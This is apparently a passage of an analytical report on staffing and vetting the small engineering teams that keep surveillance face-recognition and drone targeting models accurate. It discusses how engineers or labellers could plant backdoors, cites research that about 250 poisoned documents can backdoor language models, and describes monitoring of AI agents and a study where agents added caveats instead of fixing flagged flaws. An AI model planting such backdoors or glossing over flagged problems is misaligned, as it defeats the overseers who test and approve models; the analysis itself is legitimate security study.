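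Ukraine screens companies before letting them use the platform. Their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the companies must own no business there, be free of sanctions and stay out of occupied territory. The ministry's announcement lists these four criteria, and a cabinet resolution from March 2026 contains the rest. The four apply to the company rather than to the engineer who writes the training code. The platform would stop that engineer from taking a copy of the footage, but he could still submit code that trains a bad model.

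Russia seems to be further from such a system. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that the Russians were trying to develop something like DELTA but were behind. When different units keep footage in separate collections, the few people who know where it is and how to combine it are more valuable and would take longer to replace.

### How much of the engineering can AI agents do?

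Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps without a person directing each one, can do most machine-learning engineering but still have trouble with research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic made the measurement itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI assistance. Diario Popular's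 *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) adds that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors graded the papers the agents produced and firmly rejected both.

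Routine retraining is much closer to engineering than to research. The engineers already have a model, a procedure and a number to improve, such as the share of trucks the model misses at a fixed rate of false alarms. An agent can try many settings and keep the one with the best score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks of this kind, including making a small language model train faster. So an agent could probably already run the training step when the new data resemble what the team has handled before.

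But agents also need supervision. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working at any one time on its main internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another program reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people. A ruler's retraining team would run far fewer agents, but somebody would still have to read the worrying cases and decide what to do about them. If that person also controls the monitoring program, replacing several engineers with agents has made the ruler more dependent on that one person.

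### Chips, servers and base models

Some of the work happens outside the ruler's country. His engineers may start from a base model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained, and they need chips and servers to run it. The supplier's power depends on whether it can take back what it has provided.

A cloud company could stop retraining within hours by closing the ruler's account if the data and training code were on its servers. Some technology suppliers have withdrawn service from governments over how they used it. Russia's heavy reliance on Western servers made it harder to store footage from all its drones. Stepanenko said Russia would have to build its own cloud or get one from a partner, and Euromaidan Press considered China a likely source.

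Chips are different because they keep working after the sale. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones. US-headquartered companies made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of all the components. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics, and they reached Russia despite sanctions. An army that loses thousands of drones needs a constant supply of new chips, so an effective embargo would eventually hurt it. The computers that train the models, however, stay in a data centre and can run for years.

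Open-weight models further reduce a ruler's dependence on foreign suppliers. Their developers publish the parameters and can't switch off a copy once someone has downloaded it, although a ruler can't make them publish the next version. CSIS finds that Russia builds practical applications, including military ones, on Western models such as Llama and Mistral and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, rather than training large models from scratch. These four families are best known for working with text, but Meta has also published the parameters of Segment Anything, which works with images. A ruler who uses such models needs his own engineers to adapt them, so he depends more on those engineers.

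A ruler can also buy from several vendors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that Moscow has bought face recognition from three Russian companies and one from Belarus. A second licence may cost little compared with the rest of the system. Leaked Kremlin documents describe a three-year project, budgeted at about 11 billion rubles, to connect regional cameras across Russia. It set aside 83 million rubles a year for NtechLab licences, roughly 2% of the total.

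### What a ruler can't safely hand over

Someone has to decide what the software should look for. According to the Kremlin documents, the camera project should check people for "destructive and/or disloyal behaviour". Disloyalty isn't visible on camera, so somebody has to write instructions that translate it into things a labeller can mark, such as carrying a placard or standing in a crowd outside a court. Unlike the labeller, the person who writes these instructions has to know why those things matter.

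The same problem comes up with weapons. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of the terrain, told Euromaidan Press that AI engineers given magical data would ask what you were trying to do with it. Another drone developer, "Jack", said that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from following a small quadcopter 200 metres away, and each needs its own training and tests. An army also has to decide whether a man carrying a shovel near a trench counts as infantry. An agent could suggest an answer, but if the ruler let it decide, it would be choosing whom his forces attack.

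Such decisions matter more when nobody reviews the result. Myronenko said that in Ukraine the operator makes the final decision. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, and they seemed to select their own targets. Whoever defines such a drone's targets and sets its threshold for attack takes over part of the operator's job.

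Approving a new version of the model is also hard to automate. Software can report that the new version misses 5% fewer trucks and flags 2% more civilian vehicles, but someone has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. A model can also score well while containing a backdoor, a fault that someone has deliberately hidden in it. For example, an engineer could train the model to recognise every truck except those with a certain mark on the roof, and a test would reveal this only if some of the test pictures showed the mark. To guard against backdoors, the ruler needs people who know what to look for and who choose the test pictures independently of those who train the model.

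As the other steps speed up, approval takes a larger share of the time. Suppose a cycle takes 100 hours of work, ten of them for approval, and software makes everything else ten times as fast. The cycle then takes 19 hours, more than half of them for approval. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human review became the slowest part of the process as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A ruler could speed things up by dropping the review, but he would then be installing models that nobody he trusts had examined.

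An approved model does nothing until someone installs it. Where drones and servers accept only signed files, each file must be signed with a private key, which is a long secret number. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't produce signatures. Installation can then happen remotely, as it does with the mine-hunting drones in the US Navy's Project AMMO. Whoever holds the private key can put any model on every device that trusts it, while engineers without the key can't install anything by the normal route, however skilled they are.

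The holder of the signing key needs no knowledge of machine learning, so a ruler could give it to a bodyguard or a cousin. That protects him against an engineer installing a bad model alone, but the cousin can't tell a good model from a bad one and will probably sign whatever the engineers recommend. The ruler could instead require two signatures, one from someone he trusts and one from someone who understands the model. He would be safer from sabotage, but either person could block an update by refusing to sign. It isn't publicly known who holds such keys for Moscow's cameras or Ukraine's drones. NtechLab has said only that the customer manages its software independently, which suggests that the city may control the installation of new versions.

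The remaining difficulty is working out why a system has failed in a new way. If drones suddenly find half as many trucks, the enemy may have repainted them, but the cause could also be a new camera, a change in video compression, a batch of wrong labels or fewer trucks on the road. Retraining on new pictures would help with the paint and perhaps the camera, but not if there were fewer trucks to find.

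The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak at this kind of reasoning. They gave up their most ambitious research aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach in the days that remained. When reviewing software flagged problems with their research design, they mostly added caveats to their findings and carried on. A second test on one of the papers, with a different model, produced nearly all the same failures. An agent that behaved this way with the missing trucks might keep retraining the model on new pictures when the fault was in the video compression. Two papers are a small sample, and better models may do better, but for now a ruler would want a person who can recognise when the whole approach is wrong.

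That person is also difficult to supervise. He needs access to the footage, the training code and the results from the field, so he learns more about the system's weaknesses than almost anyone else. He can do harm just by working slowly. If he says it will take three weeks to find the cause of a fault, the ruler can check only by asking another engineer who knows the system equally well.

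## How few people could do the work?

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how many people a government needs to keep its face-recognition network or its drones' target recognition accurate. The amount of work involved still allows a rough estimate. All the inputs are assumptions, and readers can replace any they doubt.

### From hours of work to a number of people

The work depends on how many models the retraining team looks after, how often it retrains each one, and how many hours a retraining cycle takes. Dividing the total by the hours one engineer works in a year gives the number of people:

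N = M × C × H ÷ W

M is the number of models, C is the number of cycles a year for each model, and H is the person-hours the retraining team spends on each cycle, not counting the time of labellers or drone crews. W is the hours one engineer works in a year. A 40-hour week adds up to 2,080 hours a year, but holidays, illness and training might reduce that to about 1,600.

An army might use 12 models, for example one for ordinary cameras and one for thermal cameras on each of six types of drone. If the team retrains every model once a fortnight, it completes 12 × 26 = 312 retraining cycles a year.

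| Assumed person-hours per cycle | Hours a year | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62,400 | 39 |
| 20 | 6,240 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 624 | 0.4 |

Two hundred hours is a week's work for five people, which is plausible if they pick out frames by hand, restart failed training runs and write new tests each time. Twenty hours is half a week's work for one engineer, with software doing most of the selecting, training and scoring. In two hours, an engineer can do little more than read a report and sign it.

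Two hours is very little time to approve a model that will pick targets. If each approval took ten hours, approvals would keep two engineers busy all year, even if software did everything else. The work takes less than one full-time person only if whoever approves the models mostly trusts the automatic tests.

Since the inputs are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the estimated team size in proportion. At 20 hours a cycle, an army with 60 models instead of 12 would need about 20 engineers instead of four. Engineers also have other work, such as repairing broken data feeds or adapting a model to a new chip. If that takes half their time, the team has to be twice as large.

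Some weeks would also be busier than the annual average. If the enemy repaints everything at once, all 12 models will need new versions. At 20 hours each, that is 240 hours of work, which four engineers would finish in a week and a half. The ruler could hire two more people to finish in a week, but they would have little to do for much of the year.

### When the ruler's security rules set the size

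A ruler may want someone on duty at all hours who can withdraw a faulty model, for example if a new version starts flagging his own trucks as the enemy's at night. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so if each person works 1,600 of them, keeping one seat filled day and night takes about 5.5 people. He may also impose a two-person rule, under which two authorised people must approve every change. If both must be available at any hour, he needs about 11.

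The people on duty can retrain models during quiet hours. The two seats provide 17,520 hours a year, and the 20-hour retraining cycles use only 6,240 of them. So the ruler needs only the larger of the two teams, the 11 engineers from the second calculation, and doesn't have to add the four from the first.

The two numbers are equal when 312 × H = 17,520, or about 56 hours per cycle. If a cycle takes longer than that, the amount of work determines the size of the team, and automation reduces it. If a cycle takes less time, the ruler's own rules determine the size, and further automation only gives the engineers more spare time. With a two-hour cycle, the 11 engineers would spend less than 4% of their time on duty retraining models. The ruler would mostly be paying them to be available and to check one another.

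But he can change those rules. The table shows how many people he would need for the 12 models under different rules, rounded up. Staffing one seat on weekdays takes 2,080 hours a year, or 1.3 people.

| Staffing rule | 200 hours per cycle | 20 hours | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed cover | 39 | 4 | 1 |
| One person present on weekdays | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| Two people present on weekdays | 39 | 4 | 3 |
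| One person present day and night | 39 | 6 | 6 |
| Two people present day and night | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| Two people day and night in each of three specialisms | 39 | 33 | 33 |
| Two people day and night, plus a quarter more as spares | 49 | 14 | 14 |

Night cover is probably the easiest requirement to drop. Even the drones' models usually lose accuracy over weeks, so retraining can wait until morning. For emergencies, the engineers can prepare a signed copy of the previous version and show a duty officer how to restore it. With 20-hour cycles, dropping night cover cuts the team from 11 to four and keeps the two-person rule.

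Dropping the two-person rule but keeping night cover cuts the staff by almost as much, but it lets one engineer install a bad model alone. The ruler could also fill one of the two roles with trusted officers who only hold a signing key. That halves the number of engineers he depends on, but the officers could not spot a backdoor.

Specialization raises the number fastest. An engineer who understands thermal images may not be able to judge a change to the software that runs on a drone's chip, so his signature on that change would be a weak check. If the work divides into three fields and nobody can cover for anyone outside his own, each field needs 11 people, for a total of 33. The ruler can reduce that total by hiring engineers who know two fields, but fewer people can do that job.

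If the ruler employs three extra engineers, someone who already knows the system can take over when another engineer leaves, which shortens the replacement time. Each extra person might also be disloyal, so the ruler may have to vet a larger team more strictly.

### Clearview AI's dozen engineers

Clearview AI, a New York company, is a useful test of whether such small numbers are realistic. Its software lets police search for a face among billions of photographs the company has copied from public websites. Its main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook apps, iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. In a talk published by UVA Law, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill said his move from such projects to Clearview "speaks to the power of open-source technology".

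Ton-That began working on face recognition around 2015, after reading papers by researchers at Google, Facebook and leading universities. By his own account in *Facial recognition company Clearview AI seeks first big deals, discloses research chief* (Dave and Dastin, 2022), he reproduced their results, collected photographs from the internet and raised the accuracy from 70% to 99%. Terence Liu, a computational physicist, worked with him on the prototype before formally joining Clearview AI in 2021. According to BuzzFeed News, the other founder, Richard Schwartz, paid the operating costs while Ton-That developed the tools for collecting images.

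These accounts name two people who worked on the prototype, though others may have helped. The company grew from around ten employees in early 2020 to 45 in late 2021. By February 2022 it had nearly 50, including 12 engineers, and Ton-That planned to add five more engineers.

Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland (2020), gave a smaller number in a letter to a congressional committee. He wrote that three employees, all under confidentiality agreements, had access to the company's image database. The committee had asked only about access to the photographs, and someone could work on the model without access to the whole database, so we can't infer from his answer how many people built the recogniser.

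For several years, nobody outside Clearview verified how accurate its software was. The company told police in Atlanta that it found the right match 98.6% of the time in a test with a million faces. The organisers of MegaFace, a public benchmark at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that they had not validated the figure. Ekeland said Clearview hadn't entered NIST's tests because of expense and logistics, and that its engineers would have had to translate all the code into another programming language.

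In 2021 Clearview finally entered NIST's one-to-one test, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its algorithm ranked 11th on mugshots and in the top five in each of the other categories, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*.

The one-to-many test is closer to police work, because the software has to find a person in a large gallery. SenseTime, a Chinese company, had the best overall result in November 2021. Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* reports that Clearview came second in one category and in the top ten in several others. Those results were in "investigation mode", in which the software lists likely matches for someone to review. Moscow's cameras send an alert when a match passes a threshold, so the ranking is weaker evidence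 that Clearview's algorithm would have done as well there.

By then Clearview had about 45 employees, so the rankings don't show that the two men's prototype was equally good. Ton-That also told Biometric Update that the company was still rolling out the algorithm NIST had tested, which means the police had been using a different one. Still, he reported only 12 engineers three months after the second test, so a company with a very small engineering team had matched some of the world's best face-recognition developers.

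Only some of Clearview's technical staff worked on the recogniser. One ran cybersecurity, and another oversaw data collection after selling the company his search engine. The engineers also rewrote Ton-That's original code and created two database technologies, which he said helped cut the cost of processing each face by 95% between 2018 and early 2022. The patent application for the company's training method named Ton-That and Liu.

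Clearview trained its model on 70 million photographs from the internet, and used software to add masks, glasses and other distortions to them. This saved manual work, because nobody had to photograph millions of people in masks to give the model examples of partly covered faces. A police force with a similar method could prepare for some disguises before protesters started to wear them.

The case also shows that the workload formula leaves out work other than retraining. If Clearview had retrained one face model four times a year at 200 hours a time, the work would have taken 800 hours, or half of one engineer's year. But it had 12 engineers, because a company also needs people to collect photographs, run the database, improve the search and protect it all from hackers. A ruler with a finished system could manage with fewer people than a growing start-up, but he would still need some of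 them. Staff who can't change the model fall outside the retraining team, but police can't search for anyone if the database stops working.

Sometimes one person does most of a difficult job. Once Clearview's database had passed a billion pictures, comparing each new face with all of them became slow and expensive. Clearview's Liu researched a way to group similar faces so that the software could search only the most promising groups. He then built the new system using open-source libraries and spent a few months tuning it, according to Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search on an above-billion scale*. Clearview claims the change cut computing costs by 80% and let the system handle ten times as many searches. The company could hire somebody else to maintain it, but for a while Liu probably understood it better than anyone.

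### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to Probasco (2024) in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The corps used the Maven Smart System, software that shows possible targets on a map and helps officers choose weapons to strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* repeats the comparison as the most striking public measure of the productivity gain.

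The 20 people were users of the AI targeting system, not the staff who kept it running. They looked at possible targets, decided which were lawful and important, and assigned those to artillery or aircraft. They worked in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The Iraq cell had worked in a real war, with an enemy and civilians on the ground, so the two jobs weren't quite the same.

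Much of the saving probably came from bringing data together rather than from recognising objects. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Officers sometimes had to carry printouts between terminals in different places. The Maven Smart System puts the information on one screen, and by 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. The system needs people to keep those connections working, including some who never work on a vision model.

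At least 21 software and AI companies, and perhaps as many as 70, supported the 20 soldiers, according to people whom Probasco and her colleagues interviewed. The contractor ECS Federal recruited the companies and managed their work. Palantir became the main supplier of the interface, and the MORSE Corporation tested the software continuously. Field engineers from the companies joined the exercises and travelled with the corps when it deployed abroad. Project AMMO, the Navy's mine-hunting programme, similarly divided its work among several companies.

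The number of engineers these companies assigned to Maven isn't public. One engineer from each of the 21 companies would have been enough to outnumber the soldiers in the cell. Three from each would have made 63, or 210 if the higher count of companies is right. They didn't all work on vision models, and some joined or left along the way, so the number at any one time may have been smaller.

The developers worked in 90-day cycles, timed to finish before the next exercise. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, soldiers switched off an algorithm whose accuracy had fallen. So even in an exercise, the 20 users needed people elsewhere who could change the model, though they could work without the model for a time.

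The number of users has since grown quickly, but the number of maintainers probably doesn't need to grow nearly as fast, because users can share the same vision models. In May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers roughly 80,000 by 2026. The NGA was responsible for producing the vision models, and Palantir joined them to the rest of the software. CSIS also reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many engineers retrained the models.

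The Pentagon deliberately built Maven with overlapping suppliers, sometimes with several vendors working on the same vision task. This let it compare their results and drop the weaker vendors. The arrangement employed more people than the work required, but it also let the Pentagon replace any one company quickly. A ruler who fears a walkout might make the same choice.

### Vendors and drone firms without a headcount

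No early headcount as specific as Ton-That's 12 seems to be available for NtechLab or for the Ukrainian companies that write vision software for drones. More than 100 companies have access to Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom. If each had three engineers working on vision models, there would be over 300, far more than the formula suggests for 12 models. Many of these companies are competing to solve similar problems, so Ukraine has more engineers than it would need if one organisation did all the retraining.

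In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, reported that Ukraine too was short of AI specialists and computing power, and that government efforts there were fragmented. According to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), drones with machine-learning features still needed people to adapt and train their models for new or complex environments. Automation has improved since then, but a ruler with few specialists may have to run a smaller team than he would like, even if his rules for night cover or second signatures call for more people.

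ISW also reports a drone maker's account of why experience with one aircraft doesn't always carry over to another. He said automatic guidance in the last part of a flight normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting close enough to their targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres. An army with both types might therefore need different specialists, though some of these problems concern the camera or radio link rather than the model.

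### How many of the team are hard to lose?

A team of 11 may depend heavily on only two of its members. Software researchers use the term "truck factor" for the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or resign, before a project was in serious trouble.

Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, studied 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used the history of changes to work out who had written most of each file, then removed the most important developers from the analysis one at a time until more than half the files had no remaining author. In 65% of the projects, they had to remove only one or two people.

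The researchers then surveyed developers from 67 of the projects. In the valid answers, 84% fully or partly agreed that the method had identified the main authors, but only 53% agreed to the same extent with the estimated truck factor. Some projects could cope with losing their main authors, for instance if other people had read the code carefully or the authors had left good instructions.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found 315 that had lost all their main developers. New developers took over 128 of these (41%) and kept them going. The newcomers often used the software themselves and wanted it to survive. One of the main obstacles they reported was getting permission to change the official copy of the code.

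Many open-source developers are volunteers, and anyone can read their code, whereas an army's system is secret and few outsiders could take it over. But a ruler can pay replacements and order somebody to give them the passwords and signing keys. He might do better than 41%, especially if he has kept copies of everything. His main difficulty would be finding someone who can understand an unfamiliar system in time.

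If the truck factor of an 11-person team is two, then two particular people could stop the work by leaving, while the other nine may not be able to. The ruler can raise the truck factor to four or five by moving people between jobs and making them write down what they know. More people could then keep the system running, and he would depend less on any one of them. This takes engineers' time, but a team that spends most of its shift waiting for faults has time to spare.

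### Three systems

The table extends the estimate to three systems of other sizes. The lower number is based on two people being on duty on weekdays, and the higher number on two being on duty day and night. Where a system needs several specialisms, each needs its own people. For the army, the lower number is also based on 20 hours per cycle, and the higher number on 200.

| System | Assumed models and cycles | Hours per cycle | Specialisms | People |
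|---|---|---|---|---|
| One city's face recognition | 3 models, four times a year | 200 | 1 | 3 to 11 |
| A national police network | 10 models, monthly | 100 | 3 | 9 to 33 |
| An army's target recognisers | 40 models, fortnightly | 20 to 200 | 4 | 16 to 132 |

For the city, the work itself would occupy only one and a half people, so most of the team is there because of the ruler's rules. The city's range is also the easiest to compare with a real company. Clearview's 12 engineers are just above the top of that range, but they also collected photographs and ran a huge database. A dozen people therefore seems more than enough for retraining alone, but too few to run everything else a large city needs.

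The national network needs more models because police also want to recognise vehicles, number plates and attempts to fool a camera with a photograph. The work needs 7.5 people, or nine if each specialism is to have at least two on duty on weekdays. Sharing models between cities greatly reduces the number of engineers needed. If each of the 77 Russian regions that reportedly use NtechLab's software had its own team of three, there would be 231 engineers rather than nine to 33.

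The range of estimates for the army is so wide mainly because nobody has published how long its engineers spend on a retraining cycle. If software cuts this to 20 hours but the ruler still wants two people from each specialism on duty day and night, he needs 44 people. An army with old equipment, poorly organised footage and a different vendor for every drone could easily need more than 132. A small force with one type of drone could manage with four or five.

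These figures leave out backup staff, labellers, camera technicians, drone operators and most of the people who keep servers and databases running. A government that buys a complete service will probably have a much larger contractor workforce, even if only a few of those contractors can change the model.

### A team of zero

For face recognition, a ruler could even do without a retraining team and stop updating the model. At the 2% annual loss assumed earlier, after ten years it would still make 82% as many correct matches as it did at first, though he would be poorly prepared if many people suddenly covered their faces.

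The ruler could also buy finished systems from a foreign company or an ally and depend on the supplier's engineers instead of his own. Losing the supplier's updates would be an inconvenience for his cameras and a more urgent problem for his drones, provided he could keep using the installed version.

The most ambitious option is to let AI agents select the footage, label it, train a new model, test it and install it without anyone's approval. The workload formula then gives zero hours, and the ruler could drop both night cover and the two-person rule. This may already be possible for routine updates. The ruler could limit some of the risk by having the software restore the last good version whenever measured accuracy falls.

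That protection works only if the measurements are right. If the agents overlook striped trucks in the test pictures too, a model that misses the trucks will get a good score. The system would keep installing worse models, and the scores would give the ruler no reason to go back to an earlier one. Somebody would eventually notice drones flying past targets, but an operator in the field might not know why.

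Someone would still have to control the agents' instructions and the machine that signs their files. The ruler could keep the administrator's password himself and employ no retraining team, but when the drones began to miss their targets, he would have to find an engineer he trusted with the password.

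## How strictly would the members have to be vetted?

If an engineer refuses to work, his colleagues know the same day, and the ruler can start looking for a replacement. But other kinds of disloyalty may never be discovered, so the ruler has to choose people who won't attempt them.

The table lists five things a disloyal member of the retraining team could do. The entries are judgements that assume the team tests each new version and keeps ordinary records.

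| What the member does | How soon would others notice? | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to work | The same day | He could claim to be ill |
| Leaks footage or the system's weaknesses | Perhaps never | Nothing goes missing |
| Works slowly | After weeks or months | Only another engineer knows how long the job should take |
| Makes a model worse in general | Within days if the tests are good | Drift has the same effect |
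| Plants a hidden behaviour | Perhaps only when someone triggers it | The model passes ordinary tests |

Even when a model clearly gets worse, the ruler may not know whether someone sabotaged it. Suppose an army runs 312 retraining cycles a year, as in the earlier estimate, and 5% of the new versions, or about 16, turn out worse for innocent reasons such as bad labels or a new camera. If a saboteur caused one more failure, an investigator who blamed the engineer every time would be wrong in about 16 cases out of 17.

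### How much bad data is enough

Planting a hidden behaviour in a model may take very little corrupted training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models on text that included some malicious documents. They found that the number of malicious documents needed stayed nearly the same across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, and so would need more malicious documents for a larger training set.

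Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study together. Anthropic reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models across the whole range. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one part in 625,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*.

Souly and colleagues tested language models, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to software that recognises trucks or faces. They also chose simple backdoors that triggered low-stakes behaviour. But they saw the same pattern when they corrupted the data for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on new examples, much as a retraining team does in every cycle.

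If a similar number did work for images, spot checks would be a weak defence. A checker who looked at 1,000 random frames out of the 5 million in Ukraine's Avengers Labs would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one of 250 bad ones. Raising that chance to 95% would mean looking at about 60,000 frames, which takes 50 hours at three seconds each. An army could spare the time, but the checker would also have to notice that something was wrong with the frame.

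If a few hundred mislabelled pictures are enough to corrupt a model, that hardly adds to what an engineer on the team could do, since he can already change the training data whenever he likes. It matters more for the labellers, because one of them could easily handle that many pictures. Comparing his labels with other people's would still expose many of the false ones.

### The arithmetic of a small team

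If a share p of the people a ruler might hire are disloyal, and he picks n of them independently, the chance that his team contains at least one disloyal member is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The middle column of the table uses an assumed share of 2%. The last column gives the largest share of disloyal people that would keep the risk to 5%.

| Team size | Risk if 2% are disloyal | Share he could accept for a 5% risk |
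|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | About 1 in 80 |
| 11 | 20% | About 1 in 215 |
| 39 | 55% | About 1 in 760 |

A smaller team therefore needs less strict vetting for the same overall risk. This comparison slightly understates the risk from the small team, because each of four engineers probably knows more of the system than each of 39, and could do more damage.

The ruler can lower the share of disloyal members by screening. Say he has 500 candidates who could do the job, and 50 of them are disloyal. His test catches 80% of the disloyal candidates but also rejects 30% of the loyal ones.

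| Stage | Loyal | Disloyal | Risk for a team of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 450 | 50 | 69% |
| After one screening | 315 | 10 | 29% |
| After a second, independent screening | About 220 | 2 | 9% |

A third screening would reduce the risk to about 3% and leave about 155 people. By then the ruler would have rejected about two-thirds of the loyal candidates, perhaps including the best engineers. If he started with 500 candidates, he would still have enough people. In a country with only 30 candidates, two screenings would leave about 13 people for 11 posts, and he would have to take almost anyone who passed.

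The second screening helps only if it catches people the first one missed. If the ten disloyal candidates who passed are practised liars who would get through any interview, and the second test still rejects 30% of the loyal, ten disloyal people would remain among about 230, and the risk would rise from 29% to 39%. Two interviews by the same security service may be closer to this case than to the independent tests in the table. An interview followed by a check of bank records would probably do better.

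For acts that need a second person's approval, one screening plus a two-person rule is more effective than two screenings without the rule. After one screening, the chance that a team of 11 has at least two disloyal members is only about 4%, and those two would also have to find and trust each other. The second person must understand what he is approving, though, and the rule does nothing to prevent refusals and little to prevent leaks. The calculation also assumes that members' loyalties are independent, which they aren't if the ruler hires three friends from the same laboratory.

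Engineers can also turn against the ruler after he hires them. If all 11 were loyal on their first day, and each had a 1% chance of turning against him every year, there would be a 42% chance that at least one had done so within five years. A ruler worried about this would have to keep watching them.

### How the United States vets nuclear staff

The United States continuously checks the people who handle its nuclear weapons, under rules set out in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022). A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides whether each person is fit for the work. The official reads the results of a background investigation and the person's personnel file, takes advice from a medical officer who has reviewed the health records, and interviews the candidate. Military and civilian staff must take drug tests.

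The candidate has to be dependable, mentally alert and good at the job. He also needs emotional stability, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

The military vets people according to their access to weapons and their technical knowledge. A technician who modifies weapons has both, so he holds a "critical" post and normally needs a Top Secret-level background investigation. A crane operator who moves weapons without knowing how they work holds a "controlled" post, which requires only a Secret-level investigation. Clerks and cooks without access are outside the program. Under this scheme, the engineers who train and test a ruler's models would hold critical posts, and most labellers would need no certification. A cousin who held the signing key would hold only a controlled post, which seems too lenient.

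The checks continue after hiring. Commanders watch their people on and off duty, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). Each member must report anything about himself or his colleagues that might make them unreliable. Investigators recheck everyone every five years, and people in nuclear command-and-control posts may have to take random polygraph tests. The Department of Defense also forbids two-person teams in which both members have only interim certification because their investigations are incomplete. A ruler could easily apply the same rule to his engineers.

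A commander who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months at first, and for a year at most. If he decides to remove the person from the program, he must give written reasons within 15 working days, and another official reviews the decision.

At the end of 2016 the program covered 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Air Force had 5,919 of them, the Navy 3,880, the Marine Corps 693 and the Army 111. A separate reliability program covered another 36,464 Air Force security staff, bringing the total to 47,067. The Energy Department runs a closely related program, the Human Reliability Program, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). The Department of the Air Force applies its newer rules to contractors as well as its own staff. A ruler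 would have to vet contractors too if a private vendor employed his engineers.

In 2014, after incidents involving American nuclear forces and their senior leaders, the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews. GAO reports that they found the reliability programs too complex and burdensome. Inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on preparing for them instead of on whether their people were reliable. One review also found that many senior leaders didn't know about problems that units had reported in their own assessments. Inspectors have since spent less time on records and more on asking staff what they would do in a given situation.

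Paperwork should be less of a problem with 11 engineers, because one supervisor can know them all. But the supervisor must be trustworthy too, and so must the doctor who reads their medical files. In the American program, a reviewing official has to screen the certifying official before the certifying official can certify anyone else. A ruler with a dozen engineers might need several more people to vet them, and someone to vet those people.

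The program is also better suited to finding unreliable people than disloyal ones. GAO lists grounds for removal that include illness, debt, unexplained wealth, crime, drug or alcohol misuse and security violations. An engineer who secretly hated the ruler but was healthy, sober and free of debt might pass every check except the one on allegiance, and he could lie on that one.

Whether members report their own problems depends on what happens to those who do. An American technician who reports taking a strong medicine may be taken off nuclear duty until the treatment ends. If admitting doubts about the ruler meant prison, few members would admit them. Eddie Yang found that repression spoils the training data for censorship software, and it would spoil the information used for vetting in the same way.

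### Why a ruler might prefer a worse engineer

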